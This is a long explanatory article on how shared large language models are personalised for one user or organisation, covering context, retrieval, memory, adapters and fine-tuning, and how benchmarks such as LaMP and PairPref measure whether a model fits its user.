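# Personalising large language models: how a shared base model is adapted to one user or one organisation

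## What is shared and what can be made personal

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. In Anthropic's Claude models, it covers about 3.5 characters of English, according to the company's *Glossary*. At each step the program uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation depends on a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and a provider uses the same weights for millions of people. Personalising a model means getting answers that suit one user or organisation from this shared system.

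### The base model

Training sets the weights. In the main phase, pre-training, developers feed a large body of text through the model, compare its prediction for each next token with the token that actually follows, and shift the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. Grammar, facts and programming languages all help to predict text, so they end up in the weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models. The larger has 1.6 trillion weights, uses about 49 billion of them to compute any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, another Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion weights.

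A model fresh from pre-training continues text well and follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. DeepSeek took a roundabout route here. It trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Users get the single model. That finished product is the base model in the sense that matters for personalisation: the general model, identical for everyone, from which any adaptation starts. (Engineers often keep the phrase for the model as it stands after pre-training alone.)

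From then on, answering questions does not change the weights, so nothing a user types becomes part of the model. Even within one conversation, the model has to be given the earlier messages again for each reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the service as stateless by default, so to get a tenth reply, an application sends the previous nine exchanges along with the new message. Anthropic is testing an option that keeps the conversation on its own servers, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

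A software developer at a company of 1,000 people works on source code the company has never published, and she likes short answers. She asks an assistant how to retry a failed payment. The base model has enough general knowledge for a decent reply. It can explain the danger of charging a card twice and how popular payment libraries avoid it, but it may well take six paragraphs, which would not fit her preference. The reply would also fail to fit her employer, because the model cannot mention the function her colleagues wrote for this purpose three years ago, which appeared nowhere in the training text.

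### Context, retrieval, fine-tuning and adapters

The context is the text that a model receives with a request, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. If the developer adds "answer in two sentences", replies get shorter, but only while that line stays in the context. Anthropic's current flagship models accept up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's beginner lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

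Retrieval uses search to help fill the context. A program searches a store of text, such as the company's documentation, for matches to the developer's question and gives the model the best ones along with the question. The quality of the answer is therefore limited by what the search finds. A tool that matches keywords will look for "retry" and "payment" and miss a function named `chargeAgain`. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey from Stanford University, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify this kind of shallow matching as a limit of retrieval.

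Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This changes the weights themselves, so the effect persists with nothing extra in the context. Storing a separate fine-tuned model for each person takes a lot of space. Even when compressed to half a byte per weight, a model of DeepSeek's size fills 800 gigabytes, so a full copy for each of the 1,000 employees would take 800 terabytes.

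An adapter is a small set of added weights that developers train while leaving the base model's own weights unchanged. When a request arrives, the computer runs the base model and the adapter together, so many adapters can share one base model. The most common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps the adapter small by building it from two thin tables of numbers.

### One formula for all of them

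A single expression covers these methods:

y ~ p(y | x, Hᵤ, wᵤ; θ)

Here x is the request and y is the answer. Hᵤ is the history of user u, the record of what she has written, chosen or asked for. The term wᵤ is whatever a system has worked out and stored for her, and θ (theta) is the shared weights. The wavy sign means that the system draws y from the probability distribution on the right, so the same request can produce different answers. The letter u can also stand for a company, and Hᵤ is then its documents and code.

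*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler formulation, the most probable answer given a query and a single set of personal data. Dividing that set in two separates the raw record from what has been derived from it, which matters for cost, privacy and how easily a user can correct a mistake.

Without adaptation, Hᵤ and wᵤ are empty, so the developer and a schoolchild who type the same question get answers drawn from the same distribution. Each way of adapting the model changes one of the terms.

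| Method | Term that changes | In the developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the request | x | She types "answer in two sentences" |
| Retrieval | Hᵤ, or the part of it that reaches the model | A search finds her earlier questions about payments |
| Memory | wᵤ, as text | A stored note reads "prefers short answers" |
| Private adapter | wᵤ, as added weights | A small file of weights, trained on her own past writing |
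| Learned preferences | wᵤ, as scores | A setting that ranks brevity above completeness |
| Fine-tuning by the company | θ | A version of the model trained on the company's code, for all 1,000 staff |

Memory works by adding ordinary text to the model's context. The assistant writes a note in one conversation, and the application inserts it at the start of the next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all now have some form of memory (*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised assistants affect people over time, reproduces the instructions its researchers gave the model. They placed a summary of past conversations between two markers and told the model to tailor its responses to the summary, but not to state directly that it had access to it.

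Most of an answer still depends on x and θ. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes personalisation as a layer on top of an ordinary task that the model has to accomplish anyway, and points out that some tokens in an answer are more related to the user than others. In a reply about retrying payments, for example, the code has to be correct for anybody, but the amount of explanation around it reflects the developer's taste.

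That layer can still make a large difference. Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated users' preferences and used them to pick among answers that several models had already written. The baseline was to give everyone answers from the model with the highest average score. Against it, picking by the request alone reached a predicted win rate of 54%, and picking by both the request and the user's preferences reached 65%. If 50% is an even match, 11 of the 15 points gained came from knowing the user's preferences. These are predictions from estimated preferences, so they are weaker evidence than live choices by real users would be. Zervas also tried adding a sentence that stated the user's preferences to the baseline model's prompt, and this did about as well as picking among models.

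### Three places to adapt

Liu and colleagues sort the methods by the place where a user's data takes effect: the input, the model or the objective.

Personalising a model at the input leaves the base model unchanged and adds personal material to the request. This material may be a summary of the user's history, a few retrieved records, or a compressed numerical representation of either. A summary takes little storage but can omit important details, while retrieved records keep the details but may be irrelevant to the request.

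Developers can personalise the model itself by training added weights, called an adapter. They can train one adapter for all users and give it an input that identifies the user, or train a separate adapter for each person. Liu and colleagues observe that a shared adapter is easier to maintain but may blur the differences between people, while separate adapters fit each person more closely but need more computing power to train and more storage.

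The objective, the target that training aims at, is usually to produce answers that people in general prefer. It can be made personal by training the model towards answers that one user prefers, often with the help of a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will choose. In some methods, developers train several models, say one for brevity and one for thoroughness, and only later choose how to blend them for each user.

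The objective does not quite fit with the other two places, because the formula has no term for it. It determines which values training gives to wᵤ or θ, so a private adapter trained towards one person's preferences belongs under both the model and the objective. Other surveys divide the subject differently. Ziems and colleagues use the headings prompting, retrieval and personalised alignment, and put training on an individual's preferences under the last. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) sorts by capability instead, with profile modelling and memory among its four headings. Its reason is that personal behaviour in an agent (a system that carries out tasks in many steps) comes from several components working together. That fairly describes a modern coding assistant, which may read notes, search files and call other programs before giving a single answer.

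Sorting by place does, however, have the practical advantage of showing who can adapt a model. Anyone can put text into a context. To change the weights, a customer must either have them or use a provider that offers the service, and providers are offering it less. According to Anthropic's glossary, the company's programming interface does not currently include fine-tuning, though interested customers are invited to ask. The software company Tessl recounts that OpenAI recommended fine-tuning to businesses in 2025 as a way to match an industry's terminology and style. OpenAI is now withdrawing its self-serve version. Existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, according to a notice that a customer quotes in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. Most customers of Anthropic and OpenAI will therefore have to adapt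 the models through the input. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so a company with the hardware and the staff can train those models as it likes.

As a rule of thumb, Liu and colleagues suggest personalising the input for explicit facts and light background, the model for habits and style that are hard to put into words, and the objective where people disagree about what a good answer is. This is a sensible starting point, but Zervas's result suggests that the input may work for more preferences than the rule allows, at least where they are known and somebody can write them down.

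### What a person needs and what an organisation needs

A person wants an assistant to match her style, respect her preferences and have her personal facts available. For the developer, that could mean commit messages (the short notes that accompany a change to the code) that sound like her own, two-sentence answers, and not having to explain again which team she is on. Liu and colleagues distinguish between questions that need a fact from the history ("which library did I settle on last month?") and questions that need a pattern inferred from it ("how do I usually name my tests?"). The hardest requests are often those that combine the history with outside knowledge, such as a request for a new tool that she would like.

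A model adapted to an organisation needs that organisation's documents, code, rules and terminology. The developer's company may have a rule that no service writes to the payments database directly, and it may use the word "settlement" in a sense not found in dictionaries. This information is about the company rather than the developer, so her colleagues need it too, and the company can prepare it once for everyone.

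The organisation also tends to have far more text to draw on. A thousand people write every day, their work stays on file after they leave, and a business has to write its rules down because new staff must follow them. Invented but plausible figures illustrate the gap. If the developer sends an assistant 20 messages a day of 50 tokens each, a working year of 230 days yields 230,000 tokens, which fits into a million-token context. A codebase of five million lines, at 35 characters a line, comes to about 50 million tokens, or fifty such contexts. The developer may never say in her year of messages that she prefers short answers, in which case a system would have to infer it from what she did with long ones.

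A company's difficulty is finding the few relevant files among millions of lines, or deciding which files to train on. For a single person, the problem is usually too little data, especially for a new user with no history, which researchers call a cold start. Ziems and colleagues say that training on individual preferences remains hard to justify in many settings, partly because it needs a substantial amount of data from each user. The model can also overfit, learning accidental patterns from a small sample, and training costs much more than putting text in the context.

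Assistants already store shared and personal material in different places. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, reads instruction files in the codebase, where everyone who works on the code can share them, while the company's chat application keeps its memory in the settings. Both enter the same context as text, and they can conflict. For example, a developer's note may call for two-sentence explanations while a file in the payments folder requires a full written justification for every change. Someone at the developer's company has to decide which instruction takes precedence.

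## How researchers measure whether a model fits its user

A user is the best judge of whether a reply suits them, but researchers can rarely ask the people whose data they use. Many tests therefore use a record of what a person has already written or chosen. The researcher hides one item from the record, gives the model the rest and checks how closely the model's output matches the hidden item.

### The LaMP benchmark

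A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers. Salemi, Mysore and colleagues (2023) introduced *LaMP* (Language Model Personalization), the most widely used benchmark for personalisation. Papers from 2026 such as *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* and *Fast and Accurate* still use it. The original has seven tasks, but researchers also use an eighth, news categorisation, which *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) lists beside movie tagging.

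| Task | What the model has to produce | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Citation identification | Which of two papers a scientist cited | Accuracy |
| Movie tagging | The tag, out of 15, that a user gave a film | Accuracy, F1 |
| News categorisation | The category, out of 15, of an article the user wrote | Accuracy, F1 |
| Product rating | The stars, from 1 to 5, that go with a user's review | Mean absolute error, root mean square error |
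| News headline | A journalist's headline for an article | ROUGE |
| Scholarly title | A scientist's title for an abstract | ROUGE |
| Email subject | The sender's subject line for an email | ROUGE |
| Tweet paraphrase | A user's original tweet, from a neutral rewording | ROUGE |

For movie tagging, the model reads a description of a film and a list of tags that includes "sci-fi", "romance", "dystopia" and "thought-provoking". It also gets some films the same user tagged before. Suppose the film is about a lonely man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. Several tags could fit, and the correct answer is the one this user chose on the website MovieLens.

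Accuracy is the share of films for which the model picks the user's tag. A model can score fairly well by overusing popular tags, so researchers also report F1. For each tag, precision P is the share of the model's uses of the tag that match the user's, and recall R is the share of the user's uses of the tag that the model matches. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), and researchers average it over all the tags, so rare tags count as much as common ones.

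For product ratings, the mean absolute error is the average difference, in stars, between the predicted rating and the one the user gave. If a model predicts four stars for each of two reviews whose writers gave five and one, it misses by one and three stars, so the mean absolute error is 2. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared miss. Here it is 2.24, higher than the mean absolute error because squaring gives large misses more weight.

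ROUGE compares the model's text with a reference, here the text the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts the words the two texts share. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Salemi and colleagues split the data in two ways. The first keeps the people in the test out of the training data, which measures how well a method works for new users. The second uses a person's older items as the history and has the model predict the most recent ones. But even the new users can have long histories. The scientists in the citation task have each written at least 50 papers, and the Amazon customers at least 100 reviews, so these tasks are a poor test of a cold start, where a user has little or no history. Most of the material is also public, so the headline a model has to write may have been in its pre-training data. The email task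 uses a private collection to avoid this.

### Why shared words are weak evidence

Suppose the developer titled a code change "Retry failed payments safely". A model's suggestion of "Never retry failed payments" means the opposite, but it scores 0.75 on both ROUGE measures because three of its four words appear in her title in the same order. "How to repeat declined charges without harm" is close to her meaning but scores zero because it shares no words with her title.

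Salemi and colleagues themselves doubt that such metrics suit personalised text, because the calculation ignores the user. *PREF* (2025) extends the objection to metrics that compare meanings rather than words, which can match "declined charges" with "failed payments" but still don't account for who the answer is for. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) points out that many recent papers on dialogue still report word-overlap scores, although a 2016 study found that these could not distinguish good replies from random ones.

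A better metric would not remove the difficulty, because the reference is only one of the titles the developer might have written. She may also want something from an assistant that she would never write herself. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that replicate a user's behaviour from systems that cater to her preferences. LaMP's writing tasks measure imitation, which is the right target when an assistant ghostwrites the developer's emails but a doubtful one when it explains to her how to retry a payment.

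### Human and machine judges

Many researchers now give a language model a description of the user and two answers, and have it pick the answer that user would prefer. This model judge needs no reference text and can assess long answers cheaply. In an early test, *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models* (2023), a model judge ranked text generators more accurately than either human raters or overlap scores did, though the researchers had to assume what the true ranking was.

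*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) used firmer ground truth because its datasets recorded people's own choices and characteristics. GPT-4 was right 72.5% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The average drops to 65% without one of the four datasets, which was very easy because one answer plainly matched the description.

The descriptions seem to be a large part of the problem. It is hard to predict what someone likes to drink from the fact that she is a doctor. On 300 survey questions, human raters who read the same descriptions as GPT-4 predicted the person's answer 63% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. Dong and colleagues also had the models state how certain they were. When GPT-4 rated its certainty at 80 or more out of 100, it was right on about 80% of the survey questions, but it was that certain on only 480 of 3,015.

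In later papers, agreement between human and model judges varies widely. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the two favoured the same answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. Both had a written list of what the user wanted, so they only had to check the answers against it. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) used looser criteria, such as tone and fit to the user's communication style, and agreement was 59%. The human raters agreed with each other even less often, in 47% of cases. They also called 22% of the comparisons a tie, against 0.6% and 7.4% for the two model judges. Model judges therefore tend to pick a winner where people see no difference, which can make a useless adaptation look like an improvement. They also have other known biases, including one related to answer length, which matters for a developer who wants two-sentence answers.

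*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared human and model judgements of personalised answers. Using 550 conversations by 50 real users, models extracted facts about each user, selected the relevant ones and wrote a personalised answer. Human raters found this answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while model judges widely rated it as better. The models also made mistakes in the earlier steps, such as concluding from a single translation request that a user was learning French. Extracted facts were problematic 22 percentage points more often when they came from real conversations than from invented ones, so tests on invented users probably overstate how well the systems work. The human raters were not the users themselves, because the conversations came from existing datasets.

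### Four comparisons that a sound test needs

Researchers cannot tell from a score alone, even a trustworthy one, where an improvement came from. To find out, they have to run the same questions with no history, with the user's own history, with another user's history, and with a model trained on the task but not on the user's data. Salemi and colleagues ran most of these comparisons with a small model they had trained on each task.

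| What the model received with the request | Movie tags (accuracy) | Email subjects (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.468 | 0.379 |
| A random item from anyone's history | 0.442 | 0.473 |
| A random item from the user's own history | 0.497 | 0.486 |
| The item in her history that the best search method chose | 0.536 | 0.586 |

Researchers use the model's score without the user's history as a baseline. If the score with the history is no higher, the history is not helping, even if the answers look personal.

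Giving the model another user's history tests whether any example would help by showing what an answer should look like. This effect explains much of the gain for email subjects, where a stranger's email provided 0.094 of the total gain of 0.207, and replacing it with a random email from the right user added only 0.013. For movie tags, a stranger's item made the results worse, so the gain depended on the user. The last row mixes two influences, because the search selects an item by topic as well as by user. A stricter control would run the same search on another user's history.

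A user who tags nearly everything "comedy" might benefit from any history full of comedies, not just their own. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, therefore compared each user's history with random histories and with histories that had matching labels. On average, corrections inferred from the user's own history carried over to new questions better than corrections inferred from either alternative.

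Researchers can separate a model's skill at a task from its knowledge of the user by also testing a version trained only on other people's data. In tests by Sui and colleagues, Llama 2, a model from 2023, scored 0.032 on movie tagging without task training. Random guessing would score about 0.067, so the model probably often failed to name a valid tag. Training it on other people's tags raised the score to 0.470, and adding a private adapter for each user raised it to 0.619. About three quarters of the total gain came from learning the task. Without the middle score, readers could attribute the whole gain to personalisation.

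That task-trained model also has to perform well. Salemi and colleagues tested a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, without any user history, and it scored 0.647 on the version of movie tagging that tests a user's most recent items. Their language model with retrieved history in its context scored 0.564, and a more elaborate variant scored 0.661.

### Predicting a person's next message

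LaMP's tags and headlines are very different from conversation. For *YNTP-100*, Ding and Ito (2025) had 100 people chat in English, Chinese or Japanese for five days with characters played by a language model in a simulated shared house. The first four days serve as history or training data, and the model being tested has to predict what each person replied on the fifth.

Six automatic scores assess each prediction, three for substance and three for style. A fine-tuned GPT-4o mini ranked first, at 1.10 standard deviations above the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second, at 1.02, with a prompt that contained the person's earlier replies and instructions to work out their style before answering. These figures compare the methods with each other but don't measure whether any of them is good.

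The raw scores are less impressive. For the English speakers, GPT-4o mini without any history scored 0.236 out of 1 for how closely its replies matched the real ones in length. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.630, but similarity in meaning fell from 0.425 to 0.380. The model had mainly learned how much these people write. One of the style scores also favours short replies from anybody, because it measures the proportion of different words, and short texts repeat fewer words. In one case the model predicted "yeah true" where the participant had made a point about the value of routines, and the prediction got five out of five for style.

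Ding and Ito acknowledge that they have yet to run a human evaluation. They also did not test the model with another participant's four days of data, so some of the gain may come from learning how people chat in general.

### Following a preference from an earlier conversation

Other tests place a preference in a conversation and check, many messages later, whether the model acts on it. PrefEval, from 2025, contains 1,000 preference-question pairs on 20 everyday topics such as restaurants and fitness, according to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026). Unrelated conversation separates each preference from its question. The model either writes an answer or picks from four, only one of which fits the preference. The user states the preference outright in some items and only implies it in others, for example through the options she chooses.

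PersonaMem, also from 2025, adds simulated users who change their minds. The model has to remember a preference from long ago, but drop it if the user has revised it. *PersonaVLM* (2026) used 589 multiple-choice questions about histories of 32,000 tokens and 1,362 about histories of 128,000. *MemFold* (2026) used only 50 and 233 questions for the same two lengths, so comparing scores across the two papers would be unwise. With 50 questions, a single answer changes the result by two percentage points. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) concentrates on preferences that users imply in more realistic conversations.

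A model that remembers a preference can still apply it at the wrong moment. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests for this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The preference and the request are the same within each pair, but the preference should affect the answer in only one situation. In one pair, the user wants advice on what to buy at a market's coffee stall, and her stored preference is for single-origin coffee poured by hand and nothing else. She has plenty of credit in the first situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the second. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply both times from a list of four. When it had to write its own answer to the second, it still followed her preference and told her to skip the urn and have coffee later at another shop.

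The most recent scores for leading models, from September 2026, cover eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the models chose from a list, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote freely, they did so in only 3.6% to 18.3%, and the usual mistake was to apply the preference in both situations. A stricter instruction improved the choices from lists, with Opus 5 wrongly choosing the preference in 3.6% of cases instead of 11.5%, but it made less difference to what the models wrote.

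The free-writing scores may be somewhat harsh. Another language model graded the answers and failed any that relied on the preference, even implicitly, in the wrong situation. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one suggestion for each possibility, which many users would find helpful. But the models applied the preference in both situations in at least 71% of the remaining pairs, so strict grading probably doesn't explain the whole result.

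### Change over time and lasting benefit

*LikeBench* (2025) criticises existing tests for treating personalisation as a matter of memory and compliance. These tests do not show whether people like the conversations, or whether a model suits a user better as it learns more about her.

Existing tests also largely leave out real changes in preference. The developer, for example, might start to want longer explanations when she moves to an unfamiliar part of the code, and never mention it. PersonaMem uses simulated users who change their minds. YNTP-100 follows real people, but only for five days, and Zhang and colleagues left updating outdated memories to future work.

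Researchers could test the benefit of personalisation directly by randomly assigning people to a personalised assistant or the general model and following both groups for months. Users would rate the answers they received, which Dong and colleagues call the gold standard, and researchers would also check how well the users' work was going. Such a trial is expensive, and the provider may replace the model before it ends.

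## Supplying a profile or past documents with each request

The cheapest way to personalise a model is to send it text about the user with each request, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The user can write that text herself, or a program can assemble it from her history.

### Standing instructions

A standing instruction is a line that the user writes once and the application adds to every request. A developer might write, "Answer in two sentences. I know Python well, so skip the basics." The instruction adds a few tokens to each request and works before the application has any history of her use. She can read or change it at any time.

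If the request states the user's current preference, the model also doesn't have to infer it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested models on six months of conversation with simulated users whose preferences changed after events in their lives. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct advice but never says so. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations than when given the whole history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

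Vague wording is a common reason instructions fail. "Be concise" could mean one line or one page, and the user may not know which wording will get her the answer she wants. Ziems and colleagues relate such difficulties to an old problem in interface design, the gap between wanting a system to do something and working out how to make it do so. An instruction can also conflict with a request. If the developer asks for a full migration guide, her two-sentence rule should not apply, but the models that Lu and colleagues tested often applied a preference where it did not belong. She can add an exception for documents if she anticipates the conflict.

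An instruction can have less effect in a long context. Hayashi and Shin (2026), in *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 multiple-choice questions about which reply a simulated user would prefer. It got 70.0% right when given only the snippet of conversation that revealed the preference, and 54.4% when given the whole history of about 32,000 tokens. The simulated users revealed their preferences in passing remarks, so the drop may be smaller for an explicit instruction.

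Instructions also go out of date when a user's preferences change. Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about events they had planned. After 17.5% of the events, two to five of six related preferences had shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The user has to notice these changes and update her instructions.

### Retrieval, step by step

A program can search months of messages for useful facts, so users don't have to write them all down. It first splits the history into records. In LaMP, a record is one past item, such as a film and the tag the user gave it, while Hayashi and Shin split conversations into sentences. The program then indexes the records so it can search them quickly, and adds new messages as they arrive. For each request, it scores the records and puts the k highest-scoring ones in the context.

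One way to score a record is to look for words it shares with the request. The standard formula is BM25. A shared word counts for more if few records contain it, repeating the word adds less each time, and a long record needs more matches than a short one to get the same score:

score(x, d) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L)]

The sum runs over the words t in the request x. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in record d, |d| is the length of the record and L is the average record length. The constant k₁ (often 1.2 to 2) controls the effect of repetition, and b (often 0.75) controls the effect of length. For a word that occurs in n of N records, a common weight is idf(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

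The other way is to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts are largely unrelated.

Suppose the developer asks "How do I retry a failed payment?" and her history contains five records of seven words each. The BM25 scores below are calculated from the formula, and the similarities are invented but plausible.

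| Record | BM25 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Please retry the failed build on staging | 2.26 | 0.41 |
| Which payment library did we finally choose | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| Why has the nightly test failed again | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| chargeAgain safely repeats a declined card charge | 0 | 0.79 |
| That was too long, two sentences please | 0 | 0.08 |

The records are equally long and no matching word occurs twice in one record, so each BM25 score is the sum of the weights of the shared words. "Retry" and "payment" each occur in one record and have a weight of 1.386, while "failed" occurs in two and has a weight of 0.875. The program ignores common words such as "how" and "a". If k is 2, BM25 returns the message about a build and the question about a library. Similarity search replaces the message about a build with the note on `chargeAgain`, which is a much better choice. Neither method returns the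 complaint about length, the only record that shows how she wants the answer written.

The last step is to put the chosen records into the prompt. The template in *MIRROR* (2026) joins two past examples with "and", adds the phrase "Following the given patterns", and ends with the new task. When the task is to write a headline, each example pairs an old article with the headline its author gave it.

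Similarity search used to be too slow for some products. In *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, Richardson, Kar and colleagues (2023) chose BM25, a keyword-search method, with voice assistants in mind because Contriever, a popular embedding model, added 10 to 30 seconds per request. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured a median time for a complete response of 365 milliseconds with Contriever and 360 with BM25. Accuracy on movie tags was also nearly equal, at 49.8% with Contriever and 50.2% with BM25.

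### Profiles written from the history

A search returns individual records, but a request may depend on a pattern across hundreds of them. A profile can describe that pattern. To create one, a language model reads the records in advance and writes a short summary, which the application stores and adds to later requests.

Richardson and colleagues wrote a different instruction for summarising a user's history in each LaMP task. For product ratings, the summary had to name the user's most common score for a positive review and for a negative one. For tweets, it had to describe a template for the person's style. They then trained a small model, limited to 512 tokens of input, to use these summaries as profiles. When the model had to pick the paper a scientist had cited, it was right 51.6% of the time without history, 70.9% with four retrieved records, 73.8% with a profile alone, and 74.3% with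 a profile and one record. For news headlines, four records still worked slightly better than a profile and one record.

Later results are mixed. *ProTTT* (2026) reports that adding only a profile gave worse results on several tasks than using the base model alone. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found profiles more useful than retrieval when the clues in a user's history do not resemble the question. The models tested had to judge whether a simulated user's job suited the interests she had mentioned, a task on which guessing scores 50%. Six models averaged 62.2% with a profile, 60.8% with the full history, and less than 56% with retrieval, whether it matched words or meanings.

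The writer of a profile does not know what the user will ask, and may leave out something relevant. One of Hayashi and Shin's simulated users had mentioned that she preferred modern skincare to traditional remedies. When she asked about fine lines, retrieval found that remark. Her summary concentrated on her love of art and omitted it, even though summaries in this test averaged nearly 9,000 characters. Summaries did better when the right answer fitted the user's general type, and retrieval did better when it did not, though each comparison rests on only 30 questions. Using both, as Richardson and colleagues did, is therefore a sensible default.

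### User vectors

A summary can consist of vectors instead of words. A language model converts every token into a vector before processing it, so a developer can insert extra vectors that correspond to no token. A small network called an encoder reads the history Hᵤ and produces a few vectors, v₁ to vₘ, which the model processes before the vectors for the request. Training adjusts the encoder so that the answers users actually gave become more probable.

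The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several designs that give the model a user's history as vectors instead of text. UEM places the vectors in front of the request, while User-LLM feeds them in through cross-attention, which lets the model draw on a second source as it processes the text. A few vectors can replace thousands of tokens of history, but the user cannot read them to find a mistake. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a text-only service does not provide.

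### Relevant records and useful records

The developer's complaint about length was useful but had almost nothing in common with her question. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a user who wants relaxing films for Friday night. A search for similar text favours an old record that mentions Friday night but shows a taste for suspense, when a record about wanting to unwind would help more. Two useful records can also interfere with each other, for instance if the second is about films for young children.

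Irrelevant records can make a model's predictions worse. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) tested how well models could predict whether an argument would change a particular person's view. Adding retrieved records lowered the F1 score of two of the three models, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.25 to 0.13.

To teach a retriever which records are useful, researchers need examples, but nobody has labelled them. Salemi, Kallumadi and Zamani (2024), in *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, used the quality of the final answer instead. For each training request they took 16 candidate records, put them in the prompt one at a time, and scored the model's answer against the user's own. They then turned the scores into target probabilities:

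p(d) = exp(score(d)) / Σ exp(score(d′))

The sum runs over all 16 candidates. A record that led to a better answer gets a higher probability, and training pushes the retriever's own probabilities towards these targets. In a second version, the retriever earns a reward when the record it chooses leads to a better answer than the record chosen by the untrained retriever.

The first version raised accuracy on citations from 63.6% to 66.8% but left accuracy on movie tags at 39.6%. No single retriever was best for every request, and sometimes using no history was best. Salemi and colleagues therefore trained a selector to choose among six options, one of which was to retrieve nothing. The better version of the selector reached 43.0% on movie tags, but the model has to write six answers for each reply, one with each option, before the selector can choose.

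Yuan and colleagues trained a selection method on whole sets of five records so that it could learn which records work well together. The reward was the log-probability the language model gave to the user's real answer. In blind comparisons of 250 rewritten tweets, raters preferred the method's results to those of another selection method 57.2% of the time. With a 70-billion-parameter model, though, it beat plain similarity search by at most one percentage point on any LaMP task scored by accuracy or word overlap.

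The number of records included may matter as much as which ones are chosen. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu and colleagues found that quality peaked at five records. History made the result worse than no history in 23.2% of cases with five records and 31.7% with ten. Their method, which can stop after any record or use none, scored 53.9% on movie tags with a little over half as much retrieved text. When they replaced a user's whole profile with other people's records, their overall quality index fell only from 100 to 98.0, although the gain in the probability of the user's real answer nearly vanished. As with the email subjects in the original LaMP tests, much of the gain in quality may not depend on whose records the model sees.

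### Retrieval against private adapters

Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, made the first systematic comparison of retrieval with private adapters. They used FlanT5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, on all seven LaMP tasks. For retrieval, they put four records from the user's history in the prompt. For the adapters, they trained a separate LoRA adapter for each test user, 37,560 in all, on examples made from that user's history. They also combined the two methods.

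| Task | No history | Adapter | BM25 | Best retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation (accuracy) | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.626 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.387 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Product rating (mean error, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 0.176 | 0.178 | 0.186 | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Scholarly title (ROUGE-1) | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
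| Email subject (ROUGE-1) | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.412 | 0.433 | 0.437 |
| Tweet paraphrase (ROUGE-1) | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

The adapter columns show results for the largest of four adapter sizes. Averaged over all tasks, retrieval improved on the model without history by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two combined by 15.98%.

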